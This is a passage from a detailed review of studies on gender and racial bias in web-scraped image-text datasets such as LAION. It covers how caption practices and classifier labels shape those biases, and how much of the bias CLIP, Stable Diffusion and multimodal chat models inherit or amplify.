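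Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan also checked words with at least 5, 10 or 20 faces, and the link remained. So images don't seem more biased than text for this one pattern. The study can't show whether images or text lean more towards men overall, because the researchers standardised the text scores, which sets their average to zero.

The study also shows how much the overall level depends on the words searched. Men were 67% of all the faces, while the average score for social categories implies 57%. The 67% figure pools all the faces instead of averaging over categories, and it includes searches for words that don't refer to people.

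### What image search did to people's beliefs

Guilbeault and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether searching for images affects people's beliefs more than searching for text. In March 2022 they recruited 450 people from a nationally representative US sample, and 423 completed the task. Each participant in the image group used Google Images to find and upload pictures of 22 occupations. The text group used Google News to find written descriptions of the same occupations. A control group searched for unrelated things. All participants rated occupations on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

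The uploads also allow a comparison of images and text without word embeddings. Labellers marked each description as male, female or neutral. Text counted as neutral if it had no gendered names or pronouns. The average score for an occupation was 0.42 further from zero in images than in text.

This gap depends heavily on how often text leaves gender out. Suppose male counts as 1, neutral as 0 and female as −1. If people upload ten descriptions of an occupation, of which eight are neutral and two say "he", the average is 0.2. If they upload ten pictures, of eight men and two women, the average is 0.6. The pictures score higher even though only eight of the ten show men, while both descriptions that mention gender refer to a man. The gap is therefore good evidence that pictures show gender more often, as one would expect from what a picture must show, but weaker evidence that they show a more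 uneven mix of women and men.

The effects on the participants were much smaller than the difference in what they uploaded:

| Difference between groups | Images and control | Text and control | Images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of stated gender associations | 0.06* | 0.001 | 0.06* |
| Score on the implicit association test | 0.11* | 0.06 | 0.05 |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.)

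The first row measures how far people's ratings were from zero, so it covers stereotypes about both men and women. The effect was much larger than 0.06 for a few occupations, such as "model", which the text group rated −0.32 on average and the image group rated −0.62. The effect on stated beliefs is fairly well supported, because the researchers registered their plan in advance and an earlier experiment with almost the same design had given similar results.

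Guilbeault and colleagues also compared only the participants who had uploaded something gendered. Ratings were on average 0.41 away from zero for those who uploaded a gendered picture and 0.35 for those who uploaded a gendered description. They take this as a sign that a picture has more influence than a text even when both show gender. However, participants chose what to upload, as in the later experiment on age, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. According to Reese, participants also reported stronger associations when the person in their picture shared their gender.

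The implicit association test measures how quickly people sort words into groups. Participants score higher if they sort faster when male words are grouped with science and female words with liberal arts. The image group scored significantly higher than the control group, but not significantly higher than the text group (*P* = 0.09). Three days later, only the image group still differed significantly from the control group.

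That follow-up covered only the implicit test, so it doesn't show that the change in stated beliefs lasted. Psychologists also disagree about how reliable the test is, as Bri and Bayer note. Guilbeault and colleagues acknowledge this and call their implicit results suggestive.

We can't infer from an effect on people how an image-text model would respond to the same pictures. The participants already had beliefs about nurses and astronauts, and the task took them about 35 minutes. A model such as CLIP starts training with no associations about occupations and learns from hundreds of millions of image-text pairs. One proposed explanation for the effect is that people remember pictures better than words, but how strongly a model learns from a picture depends on its training task and on how often similar pairs occur in the data.

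The skew in Google's images is more relevant to models, because similar pictures can end up in training data. Guilbeault and colleagues suggest that this skew may explain part of the gender bias in image-text models, but they didn't train or test such a model on their images. They also collected each picture by searching for a category name, whereas a picture of a doctor in a web-scraped dataset may have a caption that doesn't contain the word "doctor".

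## How web captions attach words to people

In a web-scraped dataset, a picture's caption comes from whoever made the web page, who often wasn't trying to describe anyone. The alt text on a photo of a doctor might be the name of a clinic, the brand of a stethoscope or the title of a slide. A matching model such as CLIP still learns to connect the picture with those words.

### What alt text is for

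Although alt text is meant for people who can't see an image, much of it serves other purposes, as Buschek and Thorp, in *Models All The Way Down*, explain in their investigation of LAION-5B. Fewer than 40% of the images on the web have any alt text. Three websites with a lot of it together supply about 6% of LAION-5B:

| Website | Image-text pairs | Share of LAION-5B | Where the alt text comes from |
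|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 155 million | 2.6% | Users, because Pinterest turns it into the caption on the page |
| Shopify | 140 million | 2.4% | Sellers, often with their Google ranking in mind |
| SlidePlayer | 72 million | 1.2% | Apparently software, which copies the words on the slide |

One caption in the dataset is "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear". It names the sunglasses and the shop. If a woman is wearing the sunglasses, the caption doesn't mention her, because customers search for sunglasses, not the person modelling them. A news caption is more likely to mention the people in the picture, but it usually gives their names and what happened, since readers can see what the people look like.

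The crowdworkers paid to describe the Flickr30K photographs rarely mentioned a baby's race, and someone writing a caption to sell cots has even less reason to mention it.

LAION's matching step doesn't reliably favour captions that describe people. Buschek and Thorp looked at the pairs with the highest CLIP scores and found mostly pictures containing writing that the alt text repeats. At the low end, 16% of all pairs scored within 0.01 of the cut-off, so a slightly stricter cut-off would have removed 937 million pairs, regardless of what they showed.

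### One caption for everyone in the picture

Alt text is attached to the whole image. Suppose a newspaper prints a photo of a police officer leading a suspect out of a shop, with the word "shoplifter" in the caption. Nothing in the image-text pair identifies which of the two people is the shoplifter, so the model can associate the word with both.

This can produce a gender association that has nothing to do with the suspects. Imagine 100 such photos, each with one officer and one suspect. Men are 80% of the officers but only half of the suspects:

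| | Male suspect | Female suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Male officer | 40 | 40 |
| Female officer | 10 | 10 |

A researcher who wants clear cases might set aside the 50 photos that show both a man and a woman. Of the other 50, 40 show only men, so the word "shoplifter" seems to go with men 80% of the time, entirely because of the police officers in the photos.

In real data, this problem is limited to a minority of pictures. Most of the pictures with people in LAION-400M show just one person, and Girrbach and colleagues found both men and women in only 17%. But a caption can also be about someone who isn't in the picture, such as a lawyer's client.

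Words for places and nationalities attach to people just as loosely. To train their race classifier, Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for country names and for terms such as "Latina" or "Korean". They took a million people per group from the matching pictures and had three chat models label them. All three models agreed with the caption for 33.5% of the people found with the "Black" keywords, but for only 2.7% of those found with the "Latino" ones. This is partly because the models could answer "unclear", and probably also because a caption that mentions Mexico may belong to a photo of Canadian tourists.

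### Which websites the pictures come from

Researchers could check how much stock photos, news images and adverts each contribute to a dataset's biases if the images were labelled by source. The best available breakdown covers 12,096,835 image-text pairs. In *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, Willison describes building a search engine for these pairs, with counts for each domain. A program had rated the pairs as especially attractive, and they make up about 0.5% of the 2.3 billion English pairs in LAION-5B.

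| Kind of website | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fine Art America, Shopify, Redbubble and Etsy | 1,079,000 | 8.9% |
| Pinterest | just over 1 million | 8.5% |
| Ten stock-photo sites | 922,000 | 7.6% |
| WordPress blogs | 819,000 | 6.8% |

(The totals for shops and stock sites are sums of the counts for individual domains.)

More than half of the stock photos came from one library, 123RF. Researchers have studied Getty Images and Shutterstock much more often, but the main domains of those two libraries together supplied only about 25,000 pictures. Counts of who appears in them may therefore be weak evidence of who appears in the stock photos that LAION collected directly.

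A picture's domain is also an unreliable guide to who made it. Pinterest users pin pictures from all over the web, and dentists put stock photos they have bought on their websites. Wix and Squarespace, with 189,000 pictures each, host shops and many other kinds of website.

News images are the hardest to identify because LAION lists the address of the image file, which may not reveal the publication. A newspaper can keep its pictures on WordPress or on a storage service with an unrelated name. So although the largest domains don't include an obvious group of news sites, the share of news images in the dataset is unknown.

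The subset of images scored as attractive also comes from a different mix of websites than the full dataset. Pinterest's share is about three times as high, and Fine Art America, which sells prints and posters, is the second-largest domain. Stable Diffusion's later training used a larger subset chosen by the same kind of score. An image generator can therefore learn from a different mix of websites than a model trained to match images with text on all of LAION-5B.

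### Who is in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in nearly all of LAION-400M. Counts based on these labels predict much of the gender bias in models trained on the data. In September 2022, they could still download 90.7% of the pictures. A detection program drew boxes around about 277 million people. In a check of 200 pictures, the boxes were correct in 82.5%. In another 10%, the program drew a box around something that wasn't human, and in 7.5% it missed at least one person.

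The researchers then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million pictures. The classifiers described earlier labelled each person's perceived gender and race.

| | Share of all the people |
|---|---|
| Men | 42% |
| Women | 35% |
| Mixed or unclear gender | 23% |
| White | 28% |
| Black, the next largest group | about 7% |
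| No clear cue to race | more than 50% |

The 28% figure can mislead because it includes people with no race label. They are more than half of the total, so White people are more than half of those with a label. The researchers found similar results when they used the same tools to label CC12M, another web-scraped dataset.

Captions also mention some countries far more than others. China appears most often, in the captions of 1.78 million pictures, but only 24% of those pictures show a person with a gender label, compared with 36 to 38% for the United States and India. Many of the pictures captioned "China" presumably show products, and some may show porcelain. Countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia appear less often than their populations would suggest.

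### A second count, based on faces

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues sampled about a million image addresses from the much larger LAION-5B, downloaded 464,161 pictures and found 79,902 faces of at least 48 by 48 pixels. More than half of the addresses no longer led to a usable picture, and the missing pictures may differ from the ones they downloaded.

A face count leaves out people photographed from behind or cropped at the neck in fashion shots. The two face classifiers also assigned a race to every face, because they had no "unclear" option. White people were 50 to 60% of the faces. That looks like twice their share in LAION-400M, but it roughly matches their share among the people with a race label there.

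Men were about 55% of the people with a clear gender in LAION-400M. Estimates from both face classifiers were higher for LAION-5B, but they differed by about ten percentage points, so we can't tell whether the larger dataset has a higher share of men.

The face study also covers age, which the LAION-400M labels don't. Both classifiers found far more people aged 20 to 39 than equal shares would give. Women were over-represented among the younger adults and men among the older ones, as in the image searches and film data. FairFace placed the switch at age 30 and DeepFace at 40. FairFace puts only 60% of faces in the right age group on its own benchmark, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact age of the switch. Neither study labelled class or disability.

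Adding languages to LAION-5B changed the mix of people in it only slightly. The multilingual part was a little more racially diverse than the English part and its people were slightly older, but it skewed further towards men.

### Crime words

Counts of people don't show which words appear with each group. To measure this for crime-related words, Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 of them, including "thief", "fraud" and "terrorist". They excluded pictures with mixed or unclear groups, then calculated the relative difference between each group's share of the matching pictures and its overall share.

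Men's relative change was +57%. Men are 42% and women 35% of all the people, so men are 54.5% of those with a clear gender. An increase of 57% takes them to 85.6%:

(85.6 − 54.5) / 54.5 = 0.57

Women's share falls from 45.5% to 14.4%, a relative change of −68%. (The study compares pictures and not people, and its overall split between men and women is slightly more even, so 85.6% is probably a little too high.)

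| Group | Relative change with crime words |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People labelled Middle Eastern are about three times as common in the crime pictures as in the dataset overall, though a small group's share can triple and still be small. People labelled White are less common in the crime pictures than in the dataset overall, but they are probably still the largest group there because they make up more than half of all labelled people.

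For the same reason, the +57% for men doesn't mean that gender matters less than race here. Men's share could rise by at most 83% before reaching 100%, while a group that starts at 3% could rise by more than 3,000%. Ducher's Z, which divides the observed gap by the largest possible gap, is about 0.68 for men. If Middle Eastern people were 3% of the labelled people (an assumed figure), tripling their share would give a Z of 0.06. Both measures show an association with crime words for both groups, but the percentage change is larger for Middle Eastern people and Z is larger for men.

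The meaning of the words in each caption is less certain. "Battery" may refer to a phone and "assassin" to a video game. "Prosecution", "warrant" and "acquittal" can all appear under a photo of a judge. The researchers tried to leave out words that don't clearly refer to crime, but even a clear one such as "terrorist" might appear with a photo of soldiers or victims. Nearly all the crime words lean male. Among the 59 that occur at least 100 times, "felony" is the only exception, so the result for men doesn't depend on a few odd words.

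The comparison is also with the rest of the dataset, not with crime statistics. We can use it to infer what a model might learn to associate with crime, but not whether the captions exaggerate any group's real share of arrests.

### Negative and hateful captions

A broader test of tone gives similar results for gender. Girrbach and colleagues scored the captions with VADER, a program that uses fixed rules to rate text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). They left out neutral captions.

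| People in the picture | Negative captions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 21% | 0.12 |
| Men | 33% | 0.06 |
| Middle Eastern people | 40% | 0.03 |

White and Southeast Asian people had the most positive captions, with average scores of about 0.11. The difference in tone may come largely from subject matter, since a caption about a war will score lower than one about a wedding.

The faces in LAION-5B fit the same pattern, with men over-represented among angry faces (Ducher's Z of 0.42) and women among happy ones (0.19). If men are 59% of all the faces, a Z of 0.42 means they are about 76% of the angry ones. However, the emotion classifier is only 66% accurate on its own test set, and it may score the same frown as angrier on a man.

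Captions about women are more positive on average, but also more likely to be hateful. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu et al., 2023) sampled 16 million captions from LAION-400M and the English part of LAION-5B. It scored them with pysentimiento, a classifier that gives each caption separate probabilities of being hateful, being aimed at a particular person or group, and being aggressive. About 0.30% of the LAION-400M captions scored above 0.5 on at least one of the three, compared with 0.34% of the LAION-5B captions.

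The rise is statistically significant but small, at about 46 more captions in every 100,000. Birhane and colleagues put it at 12% by comparing the top of one confidence interval with the bottom of the other, but the central estimates give 15%. Birhane and colleagues suggest that the larger dataset may have drawn on worse parts of the crawl, or that its looser matching threshold let more hateful captions through. The total number of failing captions grew much more, from about 1.2 million to about 8 million, mainly because the dataset is almost six times as large.

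When Girrbach and colleagues ran the same classifier on all of LAION-400M, captions of women scored higher for hate than captions of men. This is compatible with the VADER result, because hateful captions are too rare to change the average much. Many of the high-scoring captions were pornographic. The classifier was built to detect hatred of women and immigrants, so it would tend to miss abuse aimed at men or at disabled people.

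Images often give no hint that their captions are offensive. Birhane and colleagues found captions describing sexual violence against women next to inoffensive images. There was a correlation of only 0.23 between how hateful a caption was and how sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe its image seemed. This is one reason to check captions as well as images when filtering a dataset.

### Words for sexual identity

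A photograph usually gives some cue to a person's gender, but their sexual orientation may appear only in the caption. A portrait of a lesbian doctor, for example, doesn't show that she is a lesbian. An image-text model can therefore learn which images go with the word "lesbian" only from the pictures that people chose to label with it.

In *SoUnD Framework* (2023), Díaz and colleagues examined which topics appear with words for sexual identities in LAION-400M's captions. Sexual topics were prominent for several identities, including "heterosexuality", whose most frequent topic was "LGBT Porn". For some identity words, nearly half of the uses were in sexual content.

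Reporting bias probably contributes to this. A pornographic site has a commercial reason to put "lesbian" in the alt text of its images, while a photo of two women buying a sofa is more likely to have a caption about the sofa. Both images might show lesbian couples, but a model would learn to associate the word only with the first.

Text models have a related problem, since researchers have also found unwanted associations with identity labels such as "gay" in text datasets. But a text model's training data can include novels and long interviews in which someone happens to be gay. Alt text is usually too short to include much else about a person, so each label has more influence on what an image-text model learns.

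### What classifier-made labels can distort

Almost all of these results depend on software that guesses people's gender or race, and its errors don't all skew the results in the same direction. Girrbach and colleagues found that their classifier labels White people "unclear" more often than other groups, so the real White share of LAION-400M is probably higher than 28%. The classifier also tends to confuse East Asian people with Southeast Asian people, which makes the gap between the two groups' crime figures (−22% and +20%) less certain.

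The training method favours people who look typical of their group. It left out anyone whose appearance led the three chat models to give different answers, so the classifier had little chance to learn from such people.

Ordinary classifier errors would probably make the crime associations look weaker than they are. Suppose Middle Eastern people make up 3% of all labelled people and 12% of those in crime pictures, a relative change of +300%, while White people make up 57% and 45%. If the classifier mistakes 2% of White people for Middle Eastern people in both groups, the measured Middle Eastern shares become 4.1% and 12.9%, and the relative change drops to about +210%.

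The classifier's errors could create a false association only if they were more common in crime pictures. That is possible because the classifier learned "Middle Eastern" from people in pictures whose captions contained words such as "Iraq" and "Syria". If many of those people wore uniforms or carried guns, it could have learned to treat uniforms and guns as signs of ethnicity. It would then label too many armed men as Middle Eastern, and pictures of armed men are more likely to have crime words in their captions. The human check covered a balanced sample of groups and did not test crime pictures separately. Having people label a few hundred crime pictures would show how much of the +206% comes from the captions and how much from the classifier.

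## How much of the data's bias a model inherits

In LAION-400M, men appear with crime words more often than their share of the pictures would predict. A model trained on those pictures could copy, exaggerate or weaken this association. Researchers have tested this mainly for gender, using CLIP-style models and early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

### Transfer and amplification

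*Bias transfer* is the extent to which associations in the training data predict those in the model. *Amplification* is a stronger skew in the model's output than in the data. A model can show one without the other, as three invented image generators trained on the same pictures illustrate:

| Prompt | Women in training pictures | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 80% | 80% | 95% | 65% |
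| Teacher | 60% | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| Doctor | 40% | 40% | 35% | 45% |
| Engineer | 20% | 20% | 5% | 35% |

For each of the three generators, the output is an exact linear function of the training shares, so transfer is perfect. But only B amplifies the bias, and C weakens it. We therefore can't tell from a high correlation between data and model whether the model made the bias worse.

### A bias score for CLIP

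CLIP doesn't generate pictures, so researchers can't count the women in its output. Instead, they compare a word's embedding with the embeddings of pictures of women and men:

association score = (mean similarity to women − mean similarity to men) / standard deviation over all the pictures

Suppose the word "nurse" has cosine similarities of 0.27, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.21 with four pictures of women, and 0.25, 0.23, 0.21 and 0.19 with four pictures of men. The means are 0.24 and 0.22, and the standard deviation of all eight values is about 0.024. The score is the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation, 0.02 / 0.024, or about 0.8, so "nurse" is closer on average to the pictures of women. The two sets still overlap, and one picture of a man is closer to "nurse" than two of the pictures of women are.

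Hamidieh and colleagues calculated this kind of score for OpenCLIP, a family of public CLIP-style models, many trained on LAION data. "Ambitious" scored 0.53 towards men and "bossy" 0.60 towards women. When they compared each racial group with everyone else, "terrorist" scored 1.05 towards Middle Eastern people.

The score can help measure how much bias transfers from the training data to CLIP, but it can't directly show amplification, because the score is in standard deviations and a skew in the data is a percentage.

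### Predicting a model's bias from its data

Girrbach and colleagues tested how bias transfers from data to model, using 2,261 social categories from Guilbeault's list that each appear in at least 100 LAION-400M captions. For each category, they took the pictures that had the category's name in the caption and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They compared these shares with the association scores in a CLIP model trained on the same dataset.

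| Model | Pictures used to measure the model's bias | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | From LAION-400M | 0.84 | 71% |
| CLIP | Two other sets, one with only faces | 0.75 and 0.80 | 57% and 64% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | Generated by the model | 0.80 | 64% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Generated by the model | 0.80 | 63% |

A straight line based on the training data explains 64% of the variance in gender bias between words. This percentage is the square of the correlation.

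The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. It was weaker for a second list of 356 words, which includes more general words such as adjectives. A caption with the word "calm", for example, may well describe the sea rather than a person.

For Stable Diffusion, the researchers generated pictures of each category and counted how many of the single-person pictures showed a woman. The comparison with the data is less direct here, because these models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, while the shares came from LAION-400M. The researchers expected the two datasets to have a similar mix of concepts.

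The results for race were inconclusive because too few non-white people appeared with each concept. Repeating the test on a newer model would require access to its training pictures, which many developers don't release.

### What the unexplained part may contain

Girrbach and colleagues counted only direct links, where a word and a person of a given gender occur in the same image-text pair. A model can also learn bias indirectly, through other words. If "surgeon" often appears with "scrubs", and "scrubs" often appears with women, a model may link surgeons with women more strongly than it would from the surgeon pictures alone.

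The training procedure, or the way it samples the data, may also affect how strongly a model picks up an association. The relationship between bias in the data and bias in the model isn't perfectly linear, but fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only one to three percentage points more of the variation.

Amplification may explain part of the remaining variance, but only if some skews are amplified more than others. If a model exaggerated every skew by the same factor, like generator B, its skews would still fall exactly on a straight line when plotted against the data's.

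Some of the unexplained part is probably measurement error. If a word has 50 pictures, each showing only women or only men, chance alone typically moves the measured share of women by up to seven percentage points. Errors in the gender labels add to this. If a model copied its data's bias exactly, but 10% of the variation in each of the two measures was random noise, the measured correlation would be about 0.9 instead of 1, and 19% of the variance would appear unexplained.

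Labeling errors can also make transfer look stronger than it is. If the programs that label the training pictures and the generated pictures both treat a suit as a sign of a man, their gender labels for businesspeople can match even when the people in the pictures differ.

Even a perfect correlation between bias in the data and bias in the model wouldn't show how retraining on different data would change the model. Words that appear mostly with pictures of women in LAION probably do so in most other datasets too. Some of Stable Diffusion's bias may also come from its text encoder, a CLIP model that OpenAI trained on undisclosed data. If a developer balanced only the pictures captioned "nurse", the model could still learn to associate nurses with women from pictures captioned "hospital" or "scrubs".

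The pronoun-swapping experiment on the text model OLMo 2 gives stronger evidence about cause and effect than the transfer test does, because the researchers changed the data and trained the model again. The transfer test compares different words within one dataset.

### Whether image generators amplify bias

Because an image generator's output consists of pictures, researchers can compare it directly with the training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, did this for 62 occupations, using this formula:

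amplification = |women's share of generated pictures − 50| − |women's share of training pictures − 50|

If 25% of the engineers in the training pictures are women but only 10% of those in the generated pictures are, the two shares are 25 and 40 percentage points below an even split. Amplification is the difference, 15 percentage points.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 at first seemed to amplify bias by an average of 12.57 points, but the prompts differed from the training captions. The prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never stated a gender, while 59.5% of the captions did. Caption writers were also more likely to state the gender that was less common in an occupation, giving it for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones.

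This is the same reporting bias as in the example of the thousand doctors, but in real data. Suppose 20% of all the mechanics in the training pictures are women. Removing the pictures whose captions state gender leaves 32% of the women and 70% of the men, so women are only about 10% of the remaining mechanics. A generator that matched this share exactly would draw about 10% women, and comparing its output with all the mechanics would wrongly suggest that it had amplified the bias by ten percentage points.

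Seshadri and colleagues therefore made the captions and prompts more alike, in several ways:

| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.66 points |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 points |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 points |
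| The same, but only captions that don't state gender | 2.05 points |

The 0.68 is low partly because a prompt such as "female mechanic" specifies the person's gender, and the model followed such prompts 98% of the time. The 2.05 is a better estimate of how much bias the model adds when the prompt doesn't specify gender. It is small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

The wording of the prompt also affects amplification. With both restrictions, amplification was 1.11 points when prompts for a worker began "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points when they began "A portrait photo of". A portrait photo of an attorney usually showed a man, while "A photo of an attorney at work" more often showed a woman.

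The averages leave out occupations that leaned towards one gender in the training pictures and the other in the output. Seshadri and colleagues also used CLIP to label gender, so CLIP's biases could affect the results.

The right figure depends on the question. To find out whether training adds bias, a researcher should compare prompts with similarly worded captions. But most users type short prompts, and they will see a smaller share of female engineers than the training pictures contain, even if the model accurately reproduces the share in pictures with plain captions.

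### Whether more data makes bias worse

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an audit of LAION and models trained on it, concluded that racist labelling gets worse as the dataset grows. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) found that this depends on the model. It tested 14 OpenCLIP models trained on either LAION-400M or the 2 billion English pairs in LAION-5B. Each model chose among eight labels, such as "human being", "animal" and "criminal", for photographs of 597 people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts.

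| Change in the probability of "criminal" with more data | Black men | Latino men |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models | −20% | −47% |
| Larger models | +65% | +69% |

The result for larger models comes from only three of the 14 models: two snapshots trained on LAION-400M and one model trained on the larger dataset. The researchers also couldn't control the batch size or the number of passes through the data, which probably affected the results.

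"Human being" was the only harmless label of the eight, so a model that didn't choose it had to choose an offensive one. Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels or wording could easily reverse the results, and they don't want readers to put much weight on the exact figures.

In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared the same two dataset sizes using two other image sets: FairFace, which contains only faces, and PATA, which shows people in scenes such as offices. They measured the relative gap between groups. For example, if a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminals, the gap is (12 − 8) / 8, or 0.5.

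| Model and pictures | Gender gap in crime labels, 400M to 2B pairs | Racial gap in crime labels, 400M to 2B pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, FairFace | 0.45 to 1.07 | 1.64 to 1.30 |
| Smaller, PATA | 1.86 to 1.98 | 0.69 to 1.34 |
| Larger, FairFace | 2.18 to 2.65 | 2.76 to 4.02 |
| Larger, PATA | 3.10 to 1.24 | 2.18 to 4.64 |

In Al Sahili and colleagues' full results, which also cover labels for warmth and assertiveness, bias increased with more data in 14 of the 24 comparisons and decreased in the other 10. These results don't support their statement that every measure of bias got worse.

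The racial gap in crime labels grew in the larger model on both sets of pictures, as Birhane and colleagues would predict. However, both studies used public OpenCLIP models, so they probably tested the same large model. The gaps can also depend on a small number of pictures. The larger model gave a crime label to only 3% of the FairFace pictures at either dataset size, or about 330 faces across seven racial groups.

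The source of the data seems to matter at least as much as its size. Al Sahili and colleagues also compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP models of the same size, each trained on about 400 million pairs. The OpenCLIP models, which were trained on LAION data, had a larger gender gap in crime labels in three of four comparisons and a smaller racial gap in three of four. (The paper's abstract states the reverse.) Similarly, Hamidieh and colleagues found that OpenCLIP was the most biased of their four models on gender and the least biased on race. OpenAI hasn't released its data, so we can't tell which pictures or captions explain the difference.

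Training on more languages doesn't seem to reduce bias either, judging by *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025), which tested four multilingual CLIP-style models in ten languages.

Big datasets fared better in the largest recent comparison. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-style models, including SigLIP 2. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Few of the men in the photographs are blond, so models can make mistakes by using gender as a shortcut. Models trained on more data tended to do better on the group where they performed worst (a rank correlation of 0.57). Among models that differed only in size, the larger ones did slightly worse on average.

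This test measures recognition, so a model could pass it and still associate crime with Black men. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) found that datasets filtered to improve performance tended to produce models with more biased social associations. Sarridis and colleagues found that carefully selected data generally made models more resistant to shortcuts. Better data selection may therefore help a model recognise a blond man without making its social associations less stereotyped.

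### Reducing gender bias can leave racial bias

Hamidieh and colleagues used their word list, So-B-IT, to audit four CLIP models, including DebiasCLIP, a version other researchers had modified to reduce gender bias. For each word, they retrieved the 100 closest faces from FairFace, a dataset balanced by gender and race. They used normalised entropy to measure how evenly mixed the faces were. An even split scores 1, while a split of 90 men and 10 women scores 0.47.

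DebiasCLIP had the least gender bias of the four models and the most racial bias. The original CLIP linked "ambitious" and "rich" more closely to East Asian people than to white people. In DebiasCLIP, their link to white people was much stronger. DebiasCLIP also linked "terrorist" even more closely to Middle Eastern men than the original CLIP did, and less closely to Middle Eastern women, so the gender gap for this word grew.

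The original CLIP in this audit also divides pictures into larger patches than DebiasCLIP does, 32 by 32 pixels instead of 16 by 16. Some of the difference in racial bias between the two models may therefore not come from the debiasing.

Al Sahili and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same CLIP models with and without Bias Prompts, a method that removes information about groups such as women and men from the text embeddings. The gaps in crime labels changed as follows:

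| Model and pictures | Gender gap | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, FairFace | 1.19 to 0.11 | 1.81 to 2.95 |
| Smaller, PATA | 1.09 to 0.16 | 3.59 to 1.21 |
| Larger, FairFace | 0.23 to 1.09 | 5.28 to 0.98 |
| Larger, PATA | 0.20 to 3.47 | 1.54 to 4.76 |

The method reduced both gaps in one test and increased both in another. In the remaining two, one gap shrank and the other grew. A developer who measured only gender on the smaller model would have missed the larger racial gap on FairFace.

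The So-B-IT results also show how a search can exaggerate a modest association. Suppose the similarity scores for women and men follow two bell curves half a standard deviation apart. If a search of 50,000 women's faces and 50,000 men's faces returns the closest 100, about 85 of them will be of the same gender. The two groups' scores mostly overlap, but the search returns only the faces with the highest scores, where one group most outnumbers the other.

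### The image part and the text part

A few researchers have tried to find out which part of an image-text model is the source of its bias. In *Images Speak Louder than Words*, Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied GLIP, a model that searches a picture for objects named in a list. They compared how often it wrongly reported each object in pictures of men and in pictures of women. It wrongly reported pets and furniture more often in pictures of women, and vehicles more often in pictures of men.

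Masking the people in the pictures reduced bias by 33% on one dataset and 13% on another. Replacing "man" or "woman" with "person" in the text reduced it by 15% and 6%. This suggests that the image mattered more, but the comparison is uneven because masking a person also hides their clothes and posture, while the text was only a list of objects and offered few other clues.

In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues examined eight chat models that accept images, including the more recent InternVL3.5. They asked each model whether a photo showed, for example, a female nurse, then asked again with the wrong gender. They mixed some of the model's internal values from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, and measured how much its confidence in answering "yes" changed.

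The language model's layers usually had the largest effect. In one version of LLaVA, the last language layer accounted for 65% of the total change on one dataset, compared with about 35% for each image layer tested. (The percentages don't add up to 100 because the researchers tested each layer separately.) But in InternVL3.5, no language layer accounted for more than 14%.

These results don't necessarily contradict those for GLIP. Zhao and colleagues changed a word in the question and kept the photo the same, so a large effect in the language layers is unsurprising. The effect in the image layers is harder to explain, since LLaVA's image encoder processes only the photo.

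The researchers then altered six layers of LLaVA to see whether this reduced bias, measured as the model's tendency to say "yes" to the wrong gender. The layers with the largest effects in the first test were not reliably the best ones to change (the correlation was 0.33, which is weak evidence with only six layers). Changing one of the most sensitive language layers made almost no difference, while changing the image layers reduced the bias considerably. Weng and colleagues also reduced bias more by blurring gender information in GLIP's image encoder (22% on the first dataset) than by changing its text encoder (8%).

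## Whether one model is more biased when shown a picture than when told in words

A chat model that accepts images also accepts plain text, so researchers can ask it the same question with a written description of the people involved and again with a picture of them. Several teams have done this with models released between 2024 and 2026. They mostly found more bias with pictures when they asked a model to judge or choose between people, but the results were mixed when they asked for stories.

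### Choosing between two people

The largest comparison builds on BBQ, a set of written questions about stereotypes. Many of them can't be answered from the information given, so the right answer is "unknown". In one item, a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and the question is who the secretary was.

In *Melange*, Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026) used the image generator Flux to illustrate 12,640 such scenarios about age, gender, appearance, class, race, religion and disability. They gave 23 open models either the text or the picture and counted how often each model answered "unknown".

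Every model did so less often with the picture. The drop averaged 29 percentage points and ranged from 10 to 53. The models identified the traits in the pictures with 90 to 95% accuracy, so misread pictures don't explain the result. Model size doesn't explain it either. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the drop shrank from 25 points in the 7-billion-parameter model to 10 in the 72-billion-parameter model, but the largest drop was in InternVL3.5-38B.

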